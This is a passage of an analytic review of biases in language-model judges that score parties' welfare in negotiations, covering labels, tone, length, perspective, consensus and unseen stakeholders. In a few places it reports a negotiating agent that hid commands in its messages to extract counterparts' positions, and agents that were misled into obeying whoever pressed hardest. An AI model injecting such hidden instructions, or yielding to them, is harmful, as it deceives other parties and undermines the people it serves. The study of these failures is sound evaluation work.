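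The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told who had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for how good each selector was and how strict each judge was. When they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points, effectively zero. With all ten judges it was 0.18 points, but self-preference was not significant when the statistical model let it vary between judges.

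In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally. They labelled selections for the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half the time the label was false.

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
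| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the average score by 0.43 points, and the real source made almost no difference. Six judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

A shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale is about seven points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the same shift occurred in a negotiation, telling the judge that it had played the buyer and another model the seller would create a gap error of about seven points in the buyer's favour.

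The "own" label might not affect welfare scores in the same way, though. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.20 on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. If the effect can reverse between two scores for the same proposal, we can't assume that the label would raise welfare scores. A judge might give itself a higher score for negotiating skill but not for how well off it ended up.

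The blind result also may not carry over to negotiations. Judges didn't favour their own choices when nothing in the text sounded like them, but a negotiation transcript is full of each agent's own wording, and a judge could favour that wording even with all the names removed. Real model names can also affect scores, because models have reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment in which the name "Claude" raised scores from every judge tested, including judges from other companies.

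### Experts, unknown authors and old dates

Labels that have nothing to do with the judge can also affect its choices. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a sentence stating who had written each text, or when. They then swapped these descriptions without moving the texts.

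| Judge and material | Labels exchanged | First text chosen | First text chosen after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | First by an expert, second by an unknown source | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, answers | First from 2025, second from 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | First by a person, second by a language model | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | First by a person, second by a language model | 83% | 61% |

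These are among the largest effects. Several others were three to seven percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 pairs. Both models ranked texts labelled as human first, those labelled as a language model's second, and those from an unknown source last. Preferring a newer answer to a factual question is sometimes reasonable, but here only the label changed.

The judges had to explain every choice. They never mentioned the labels in their explanations, citing instead qualities such as clarity and completeness. Someone who checked for bias by reading these explanations would have found no sign of it.

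The study also shows why swapping only the source labels isn't enough. Over the six arrangements of labels, GPT-4o chose the first story about 70% of the time on average. The stories never changed places, so we can't tell whether the first ones were better or GPT-4o favoured whatever came first.

Negotiation transcripts contain similar labels when they identify a party as a lawyer, a first-time buyer or an AI agent. The experiment suggests that such words could affect which party a judge prefers, but it doesn't show whether they would raise or lower a welfare score. A judge that respects experts might assume that the lawyer got a good deal, or it might give the lawyer a low score for failing to do better.

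### Jurors and defendants

Of these experiments, a simulated jury comes closest to varying a party's social identity. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 500 disputed criminal cases and 12 juror profiles, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each of 20 models played every juror. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000. A legal expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

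Each case had two versions with the same events and evidence but different defendants. One defendant fitted a stereotype that might win sympathy from one political side, and the other contradicted it. For example, a poor 37-year-old Black woman became rich and educated in the other version, and a successful, grumpy 49-year-old white man became poor and empathetic.

With nearly all the models, jurors whose politics matched the stereotype gave a less severe verdict to the defendant who fitted it than to the one who didn't. Jurors with the opposite politics did the reverse. Conservative jurors were also harsher overall than neutral ones, who were harsher than liberal ones. These differences appeared before the defendants had said anything. The defendants' statements generally helped them more if their background suited the juror's politics.

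The direction of these effects is more informative than their size, because the models were partly following instructions that included the line "your role background may affect your decision". In the examples above, wealth, education or temperament changes within each pair while age, race and gender stay the same, so those comparisons can't show whether a defendant's race or gender affected the verdict.

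The experiment is more relevant to judges that take on a character than to neutral ones. If a prompt asks a judge to score a rent dispute "as a small landlord would", the scores may favour the landlord. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had no such role when it checked other models for signs of favouring one country over another in international conflicts. Hiding the countries' identities changed its scores only slightly.

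### Answering as the party or as an observer

In some studies, the judge answers as if it were one of the parties, which is how it rated each party's satisfaction in the simulated mediations between Chinese villagers. In others, including SOTOPIA, it answers as an outsider. Its answer can change a great deal depending on which view it is asked to take.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models judged every reply twice, once in the role of the poster and once as an observer predicting the poster's reaction.

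As observers, all eight models predicted fewer changes of mind. The change was most striking for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. As the poster, it missed a real change of mind in 8.0% of its judgments and wrongly reported one in 37.6%. As an observer, it missed one in 38.2% and wrongly reported one in 8.6%. Exactly half of the replies had worked, so these figures imply the following totals:

| | Replies that changed the poster's view |
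|---|---|
| According to the posters | 50% |
| According to the model, as the poster | 80% |
| According to the model, as an observer | 20% |

The model was wrong in about 46% of its judgments whether it took the poster's place or watched from outside. It reported a change of mind too often as the poster and too rarely as an observer. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and tends to give in to it, as chatbots often do with users.

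Being persuaded by a reply is different from being satisfied with a deal, but if a similar shift affected satisfaction, a judge's scores for a party whose role it plays wouldn't be comparable with its scores for a party it only observes. This could easily happen when an AI agent negotiates for one side and then reports how both sides did. In the campsite tasks, GPT-4 took the place of one camper and estimated the satisfaction of both. A judge that treats both parties the same way may still get each party's satisfaction wrong, but the errors are more likely to cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

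In the study of older adults and a robot, changing the perspective made no detectable difference, but the models answered as the robot rather than as the person whose feelings they were predicting.

### Hearing only one side

People often describe a dispute to a chatbot and ask who was right, so a judge may see only one side's account. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 such conflicts, each told once by each side, and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner, while the mother's version describes a "much-needed night" out with colleagues.

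DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers in 82.3% of conflicts when the researchers used its API, and in 43.0% when they used the public chat website. ChatGPT's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher on its website than through its API. Testing a model through one of these routes may therefore reveal little about how it judges through the other.

Clearing both people isn't always inconsistent, since people can quarrel without either being in the wrong, and the models could answer only yes or no. But the online community that the conflicts came from had blamed one side in each. The two versions also differ in how they describe events, not just in who is speaking. The mother calls her night out "much-needed", and a judge that reads only her version has no reason to doubt it.

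Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of a one-sided argument more directly. Each model first decided a case from the facts alone, then saw the same facts with an argument for the party it had ruled against and nothing from the other party. Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning changed its decision in 7% of trials, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning did so in 93%. The larger closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all changed their decisions in less than 20% of trials, while most of the smaller or open models did so in over 70%.

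At least one of the larger models was less firm in conversation. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning changed its decision in 55% of trials when the argument came as a reply to that decision, compared with 11% when the argument was presented without it. A party that can dispute its first score with the judge may have an advantage over one that can't.

The effect of siding with someone on a welfare score is harder to predict, because it depends on whether that person complains or boasts. Suppose a buyer and a seller each gained 50 points from a deal, and only the buyer talks to the judge. If the buyer complains and the judge believes every word, it might score the buyer at 35 and the seller at 50. The gap error is then 15 points in the seller's favour, even though the judge took the buyer's side. Anyone using those scores to decide compensation would pay the buyer for a loss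 that never happened. A buyer who boasted about the same deal would get a higher score and might owe the seller money.

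## Experiments on politeness, emotion and length

A complaint or a boast is a claim about the result, so a judge can check it against the terms of the deal. Tone is harder to handle because it is partly evidence of the result. Suppose the seller of the folding bike would accept as little as $35 and the buyer would pay up to $70. The buyer writes, "That price is a joke. $36 or I'm gone." The seller replies, "Of course, no problem at all, and thank you so much for your interest!" The seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $34. A judge that takes the seller's cheerfulness as a sign of a good deal might put the seller's gain at $15. If it scores the buyer correctly, the gap error is $14 in the seller's favour.

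Whether the judge was wrong to use tone depends on the standard. If it has to score payoffs and can see both parties' limits, the price determines the payoffs and tone should have no effect. If it has to score subjective value, tone is relevant, as the emotion labels in the jersey disputes showed. But one party's manners are also evidence of how the other party was treated. The rude buyer probably did better by both standards, because the seller accepted a low price and was insulted, while the buyer was treated courteously.

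Tone may even help a judge estimate payoffs when it can't see the limits. In the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, warm agents earned less from completed deals but left their counterparts more satisfied. Agents with dominant instructions earned more from completed deals, although the two sides together created less value. So when there is a deal, a judge that gives a friendly party a higher payoff score is going against the average pattern.

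That pattern has large exceptions. One agent ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and in the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. Another agent claimed the most value of all. It hid commands in its messages that made its counterparts reveal their positions, and their satisfaction ranked in the bottom 4%. A judge that inferred payoffs from how pleasant an agent was to deal with would badly misjudge the first agent's payoff.

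Those satisfaction ratings came from AI agents. Of the measures discussed here, they and the fairness ratings in the next experiment are the most similar to welfare scores. In the other studies, the judge decides whom to trust, which answer is better or who committed a crime. Those studies can show what sways a judge, but not how much it would change a welfare score.

### Five tokens each, take it or leave it

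In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Binkyte (2025) varied tone, explanation and outcome separately. One GPT-4 agent proposed a way to divide ten tokens, and another rated the proposal's respectfulness and its explanation from 1 to 5, then accepted or rejected it. The proposer was either respectful or dismissive, and either gave clear reasons or didn't. The split was 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3 in the proposer's favour, and the task was either collaborative or competitive. Binkyte ran each of the 24 combinations five times.

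The table covers the 40 proposals for an even split, averaged over the two kinds of task.

| How the proposer offered five tokens each | Respect rating | Explanation rating | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectfully, with clear reasons | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Respectfully, without clear reasons | 4.9 | 2.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Dismissively, with clear reasons | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6 of 10 |
| Dismissively, without clear reasons | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7 of 10 |

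A dismissive tone halved the respect rating, from about 5 to about 2.5, and reduced acceptances from 20 out of 20 to 13 out of 20. The second agent accepted 16 of 20 even splits with clear reasons and 17 of 20 without, contrary to Binkyte's conclusion that the quality of the explanation also affected acceptance when the split stayed the same. Explanation may have mattered for the 6:4 split, but the agent accepted only three of those 40 proposals, all of which were respectful, gave clear reasons and came from the collaborative task. It refused every 7:3 split, so the division of tokens mattered far more than the manner of the offer.

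The ratings show that GPT-4 can recognise rudeness when told to look for it. The second agent's instructions told it to assess how respectful the tone was and to decide on "perceived fairness", so some effect of tone was almost certain. The sample instructions don't mention what would be lost if the agent refused. The seven refusals of an even split are weaker evidence than they appear, because they involved only five different messages, two of which the agent refused in both kinds of task.

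The content of the messages also changed with their tone, because the proposer wrote a new message for each style. One dismissive message claimed the "most complex and critical" work for the proposer, which an agent could object to however politely it was put. These differences in content may also be why explanations got lower ratings when they came with a dismissive tone.

Still, the experiment shows how a good judge would have to score payoff and treatment. Whenever the second agent accepted an even split, it got five tokens, so its payoff score should be the same whatever the tone. Its score for how the other side treated it should be much lower after "End of discussion" than after a courteous letter. A single score for how well the agent did would mix the two. When the agent refused, tone had changed the outcome, and a judge would be right to lower both parties' payoff scores if they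 got nothing without a deal.

### The same message with different manners

A cleaner test changes the wording of a message but keeps its content. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, ran such a test in Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to survive among five villagers. The players all run on a DeepSeek model. Each day they discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. They also rate one another's reliability from 1 to 10.

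The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the day with one player's messages rewritten. In some replays all of that player's accusations and requests were blunt, and in others they were all friendly. For example, "vote to execute P2 today" became "let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2 today". In two other settings, the tone depended on whether the speaker trusted the listener.

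The experiment also included replays of each day without any rewriting. In these replays, 16% of the other players' votes changed and their trust ratings moved by an average of 0.62 points. Without this control, someone comparing one polite game with one blunt game could easily have mistaken that variation for an effect of manners. Rewriting added at most 0.01 points to the movement in trust and had no clear effect on votes.

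The main measure doesn't distinguish rises in trust from falls. In a separate analysis of direction, consistently friendly messages lowered the villagers' trust in the speaker by a tiny 0.08 points, a result Li and colleagues treat as exploratory. They also rewrote messages with simpler or richer vocabulary, which is relevant to parties who negotiate in a second language. Trust again barely changed, and small changes in votes were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

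This result doesn't contradict Binkyte's. Nobody told the Werewolf players to assess tone, and none of the rewrites was meant to be insulting. About 88% of comparable remarks in ordinary games were already blunt, so making a player consistently blunt changed little. Showing which of these differences matters would take a test with real rudeness and a neutral prompt.

The study also shows how hard it is to change a message's politeness without changing its meaning. Li and colleagues left out hints because two researchers agreed that the meaning had survived in only one of 13. One direct accusation had become "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." They also left out hedged politeness because it makes the speaker sound less committed. In a negotiation, "I was hoping for around $60" is more polite than "I need $60", but it also invites a lower offer, so a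 judge might be right to score the two differently.

The bias catalogue by Ye and colleagues includes a preference for certain emotional tones, such as cheerful or angry. Emotion had small effects in at least one test of answer quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added emotional tone to answers and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, score them. The average score was 5.84 for the original answers, and 6.01 and 5.77 for the two emotional versions. The answers in this test had no parties, so a welfare judge may give emotion much more weight, because it can be evidence of how a party felt.

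### The case of the missing necklace

The way an argument is made can also affect judgments about facts. In a proposed safety method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The main results all concern human judges, 369 people who each read one debate and chose a side, with a bonus for getting it right.

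Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a style designed to exploit a known bias.

| Style | What one side did | Shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Added a second supporting reason | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Rearranged its information to exploit first impressions | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 points |
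| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |

None of the four shifts is statistically significant alone, but they average 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The longest argument had the largest effect, but it also contained an extra reason and more facts, which a judge could reasonably find more convincing. As with courtesy, some of the apparent bias may be a response to evidence.

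People chose the side with the added style 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates, 71% of people chose the first speaker. Adding a style therefore brought the first speaker no visible gain but raised the second speaker's share from 29% to 50%. This comparison is rough because only 72 people judged the plain debates, but it suggests that the styles mainly helped the side that was behind.

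Only 30% of people who read an altered debate identified the side with the added style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for speaking first. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could come from how hard the stories were. Among people who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories, and 51% and 29% in the second. With only four stories, the two harder ones could easily have ended up in the same pair by chance. Running each debate in both orders would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

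Language models took part only in preparing the debates. Six of them judged each altered version, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the added style and none moved away. Because of this selection, the models' results on the altered debates can't be used to measure how easily models are swayed, and people may have seen unusually effective examples.

The models' verdicts on the four plain debates don't have this problem. The models chose the first speaker in nine of 24 verdicts, or 38%, compared with 71% for people reading the same debates. Four debates are too few to establish that models prefer the second speaker, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the human result applies to models.

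The study is about who committed a crime rather than who gained from a deal. It is still relevant to welfare scores because jargon and extra length may also sway the human raters researchers use to check model judges.

### The party that talks more

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, had people and three models compare pairs of spoken AI answers and counted how often each chose the longer one.

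| Judge | Chose the longer answer | Longer minus shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 17.3 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 4.1 points |

Du and colleagues conclude that models overvalue length substantially more than people do, but the figure they cite, 17.3, comes from one model. Gemini's preference for length was less than a third of people's, and even Qwen chose the longer answer only about two percentage points more often than people did, with overlapping confidence intervals.

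Choosing the longer answer may not have been a mistake, either. Very short answers did poorly in the benchmark, presumably because they left out things the user needed. Nobody padded an answer without improving it and asked the judges to compare it with the original, so the figures combine a preference for length with a preference for content.

The judges in MTalk-Bench chose the better of two separate answers, so we can't infer from their choices that a judge would think the more talkative party in a negotiation ended up better off. In a negotiation, both parties' words are in the same transcript, and the one who talks more could be explaining a strong case or pleading from a weak position. If judges did favor the more talkative party, they would tend to favor AI agents over people, since people in SOTOPIA wrote much less per turn than GPT-4 did.

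Length could also affect scores even if the judge has no preference for it. A judge may score a party that reveals little too close to the average, as with the sellers in the jersey disputes. When a quiet party does well, this effect is easy to confuse with a preference for length, because both would make the judge score the party too low. Cases where the quiet party does badly can distinguish them, since a judge that prefers length would still score it too low, while one that only lacks information would score it too high.

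A researcher could separate the effect of length from the effect of added information by lengthening one party's messages with repetition. A judge biased toward length would raise that party's score whether the party had done well or badly. If the researcher instead added real details about a party that had done badly, a good judge should lower that party's score.

### Careful reasoning, wrong answer

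An answer can also look better than it is because it follows an orderly procedure or appears to have other people's support. In *The Formalism Trap*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for this effect in 22,500 records of AI models solving problems in general knowledge, programming and conversation. The prompts contained a misleading wrong answer and described fictitious AI agents working on the same problem. A model from a different company then judged each solution and scored, from 1 to 5, how rigorously the reasoning supported it.

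Shehata and Li compare this score with whether the answer was correct, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

dissonance = (rigour score − 1) / 4 − correctness

A wrong answer with the top rigour score has a dissonance of 1. The judge counts as "captured" when dissonance is above 0.5, which requires a rigour score of 4 or 5 for a wrong answer. This happened in about 8.7% of cases, or roughly 2,000 records.

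To find out what these cases had in common, they had Gemini 3 Flash read every record and label its most notable features. They sorted the labels into 531 categories and fitted a formula to predict capture from them. Labels for social conformity and false consensus were the strongest predictors, and labels for obscure procedure and invented logic also ranked high. The formula gave a captured record a higher risk than an ordinary one about 88% of the time, or 75% for a type of problem it had not been fitted to.

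The labels are weak evidence about causes, because Gemini was given the judge's scores and the correctness of the answer before it chose them. One of the strongest predictors, "evaluator capture", is nearly the same thing as the outcome. To check the labels, the researchers counted lists, brackets and blocks of code in each solution. Solutions with labels for showy procedure contained more of them, but the correlation was only 0.16. The researchers never added a list or a claim of consensus to an otherwise identical solution, so we don't know whether either would have raised its score.

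The meaning of "capture" is also unclear, because Shehata and Li describe correctness in one place as the judge's own verdict and in another as a fixed measure of accuracy. If it was the judge's verdict, the judge marked the answer wrong and still rated the reasoning as rigorous. Both ratings could be right, since a careful argument can reach a false conclusion.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* offers more direct evidence about consensus, because it added statements about majority opinion to the material being judged. These statements lowered Llama's scores by about two points on two reasoning benchmarks and by about 1.2 points on tests of knowledge, far more than emotional tone did. This experiment, too, concerned the quality of answers, and a newer judge might be less affected.

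The parties to a negotiation often say themselves that they followed a procedure and reached a consensus. For example, the dispute over the dead sheep could end with a statement that everyone had considered each person's responsibility and agreed on the payments. A researcher could have a judge score the payoff of Zhang, the sheep's owner, with and without that statement. The payments are the same in both versions, so any rise in the score when the statement is included would be an error.

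## Groups: majorities, minorities and people who do not speak

Zhang, who ended up paying a large part of the cost of the dead sheep, was one of three people in the dispute. In a larger group, a judge can score almost everyone correctly and still misjudge the person who lost most.

### Five flats and a row of bins

Suppose five households share a courtyard and agree to move the bins from the gate to under flat 5's window. Every household starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Four of them gain 10 points each from a tidier entrance, and flat 5 loses 35.

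| | Flats 1 to 4, each | Flat 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After, true | 60 | 15 | 51 |
| After, judged | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Level error | 0 | +45 | +9 |

If the judge has to give the group a single score, the correct average is 51. That is a slight improvement on 50, and it doesn't show that one household is far worse off.

Asking for a score per household helps only if the judge detects the loss. Suppose it is given the messages about the bins, where four households welcome the plan and flat 5 writes "Fine." It might give all five a 60, which is right for every household except flat 5, whose true score is 15. The judge then gets the gap right in six of the ten pairs of households. In the four pairs that include flat 5, the gap error is 45 points in flat 5's favour, so nobody would think of compensating flat 5. The worst-off party's score would normally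 expose such a loss, but no way of combining the scores can recover a loss that the judge never recorded.

The usual statistics make this judge look better than it is. It labels every household as having gained, which is correct in 80% of cases but gives a kappa of zero. Its mean absolute error is 9 points. In a block of 100 flats with only one such losing household, that error would fall to 0.45 points, even though the household would be just as badly off.

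### Does this summary reflect your view?

Public consultations have this problem on a larger scale, because a few pages have to represent hundreds of people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions for testing how well language models summarise them. It covers ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how to change the tipping system. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote down their opinions, giving 3,000 in total. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of different-sized batches of these opinions.

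Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary on the same four points.

Being represented in a summary differs from being well off, but the people whose views were summarized gave the ratings themselves, and the same summary could please one reader and disappoint another. A judge faces the same difficulty when it scores several parties to one deal.

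The researchers gave language models the same material, including each person's written opinion, and asked them to predict the ratings. On 900 test cases, no general-purpose model's predictions correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings. For representation and policy approval, the better models reached about 0.30 to 0.35. Worked examples sometimes helped a little. With five, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representation but only 0.12 on informativeness.

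A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in people's ratings. These judges could also read an opinion that each person had just written out, whereas a judge of a group discussion usually has less to go on, such as the one word that Flat 5 wrote.

### A small model trained on the ratings

The researchers then trained a judge, DeliberationJudge, on the other 3,600 sets of ratings. It is built on DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Given a question, a person's opinion and a summary, it outputs four scores between 0 and 1. Its overall correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It took about 0.03 seconds per case, while most of the larger models took more than eight seconds.

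Worked examples narrow this lead. With five examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rank correlation with people, averaged over the four ratings, is 0.27, compared with 0.45 for DeliberationJudge. A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers collected opinions and ratings on two new questions, about mobile phones in schools and flexible working.

| DeliberationJudge's rank correlation with people | Representation | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
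|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten questions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Two new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

A larger model didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1, trained on the same ratings, fell from 0.29 to 0.16 on representation.

The researchers split the ratings between training and test at random, which may explain some of this drop. Six people had rated each summary, so nearly every summary in the test had also appeared in training with somebody else's rating. DeliberationJudge could have learned which summaries people generally liked. That would not help it with a new question or with telling apart two people who read the same summary, which a judge of several parties has to do. Checking whether DeliberationJudge correctly ranks the six readers of a single summary would show how much of the 0.48 comes from matching summaries to people.

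### Is the summary biased, or the judge?

The researchers used DeliberationJudge to find out whether summaries by 18 language models neglect minority opinions. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. According to DeliberationJudge, the summaries were less representative of people who answered yes than of everyone else, by as much as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

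These numbers look tiny because the researchers converted each point on the original five-point scale to 0.125, so 0.08 is almost two-thirds of a point and 0.02 is about a sixth.

Some people wrongly think their opinion is unusual. One person in the self-described minority on tariffs had only said that more data was needed, as many others had. So the researchers also used software to find opinions that differed from the others in wording and ideas, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The two methods picked out groups that overlapped by less than 10%. The opinions the software found also received lower scores. Across all ten original questions, the average difference was 0.036, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

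It is tempting to conclude that the summaries leave minorities out, as the researchers do. But DeliberationJudge produced all of these scores, so there are two possible sources for the difference:

measured gap = real gap in representation + judge's gap error

Suppose a summary says that AI helps people with their hobbies. The kombucha maker might feel well represented and give it a 4. A judge that has rarely seen an opinion like this in training might fail to connect it with hobbies and predict a 3. The summary would then be fair and the judge biased, but the measured gap would be the same as if the summary had left hobbies out. The comparison with random groups can't distinguish these two cases, because it rules out only group size as the cause of the gap.

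I suspect that the judge causes part of the gap, because the gap was nearly the same for all 18 models, between 0.031 and 0.040, although they ranged from GPT-5 to a Qwen model small enough to run on a phone. I would expect such different models to differ more in whom they leave out, whereas a bias in the judge they all shared would add a similar amount to each. But this is weak evidence, since any short summary of hundreds of opinions has to omit most of the rare ones, which could also make the gaps similar.

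The judge's errors could also make the gap between minority and majority look too small. DeliberationJudge's ratings of representation correlate with people's ratings at about 0.5. As with the sellers in the jersey disputes, a judge with that correlation tends to shrink differences between people to about a quarter of their true size. If it shrank the gap between minority and majority as much, the real gap would be about four times the measured one.

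The judge's accuracy for minority participants would settle this, but the paper reports accuracy only for all participants together. A researcher could check with existing data, since each of the 900 people in the test wrote an opinion and gave a rating. The researcher could run the same software on those opinions, pick out the most unusual tenth, and see whether DeliberationJudge underrates how well represented their writers felt.

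### Groups that agree too easily

A judge reading a group discussion also has to work out how far the members agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, studied a related question by having language models re-enact real discussions. In the original discussions, groups of about four people tried to solve a logic puzzle by choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Everyone gave an answer before the discussion began.

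Shao replayed 100 of these groups, replacing each person with an agent that started from that person's answer and didn't know the correct answer. The agents all ran on a DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. A group counted as in full consensus if all its final answers were identical, whether or not they were right.

The fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every person had spoken.

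| | Reached full consensus |
|---|---|
| People | 51.1% |
| Agents, chat mode | 85.2% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 95.6% |

The differences of 34 and 44 percentage points have wide confidence intervals (19 to 49 and 30 to 59), but both are clearly above zero. They also persisted when Shao stopped ending discussions early once the agents agreed. The model already knowing the answer to a famous puzzle could also explain the results, so Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning agents still reached consensus in 98.7% of groups, but 74% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer.

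About 20% of the people never posted a message, compared with 0.2% of the agents. The consensus rate for the human groups depends heavily on whether these silent members are counted. If their last recorded choice counts, 24% of the 100 groups reached full consensus. If only the people who posted count, 57% did.

In about 33 groups, everyone who spoke agreed in the end, but a silent member's last recorded choice was different. Some of those silent members may have changed their minds without updating their answer. Someone reading only the messages would think all of these groups were unanimous.

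Shao's agents took part in the discussions, so the study doesn't show that a judge reading a transcript would overestimate agreement. The results also may not apply to contentment, because a logic puzzle has a right answer, and on a subjective task Shao found the opposite problem, that agents agreed too little.

Many of the transcripts researchers use to test judges come from simulated negotiations, which may contain far fewer silent or unconvinced members than real ones. A judge that always reported full agreement would be correct for 96% of the reasoning-mode groups in the table but only 51% of the human groups. A high score on simulated groups may therefore be a poor guide to how well the judge would assess groups of people.

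### People outside the conversation

A deal can also affect people who do not appear in the transcript, even as silent participants. Suppose the buyer of the folding bike wants it for a teenage daughter and accepts a lower price instead of having the latch repaired. The buyer saves money and the seller avoids the repair. A judge could score both of them correctly and still give no score to the daughter, who has the most to lose because she will ride the bike with the faulty latch.

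*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "indirect stakeholders" for people who are affected by a system without using it, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with an AI system. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) that most of 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI harmed people who hadn't used the system. But reported incidents aren't a representative sample, and an earlier analysis of incidents with all kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the direct user.

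There is reason to doubt that language models consider people who do not speak. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let researchers try to mislead AI agents for two weeks and concluded that the agents had no coherent model of whom their actions might affect, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. An agent with that tendency could overlook someone who never speaks.

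In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test. They built 2,902 harmful requests of the kind a person wearing smart glasses might make, each with a few seconds of video from the wearer's viewpoint. They asked nine models what the user wanted to do and whether it could cause harm, and if so, to whom and how. They counted a request as understood if the model identified the action and described the harm well enough. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and its verdicts mostly matched those of three human reviewers.

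| Who the request could harm | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemini 3 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in view | 60.3% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| A particular person or group not in view | 56.5% | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Nobody in particular | 41.7% | 67.0% | 80.7% |
| The user | 25.7% | 46.8% | 65.0% |

All nine models were worse at naming the harmed party in the second row than in the first, and worse still in the third. But the drop for people out of view is small in the three models shown here, and part of the drop in the third row is unavoidable, because a request that singles nobody out gives the model less to identify. These models had also just been asked to look for harm, while a judge whose prompt mentions only the buyer and the seller gets no such reminder.

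The last row is more surprising, because the user is present and speaking. The models most often called these requests harmless, and Han and colleagues suggest that they may treat a risk to oneself as a personal choice. A welfare judge that reasoned this way would overestimate how well off a party was after willingly agreeing to terrible terms.

### Knowing who is at risk

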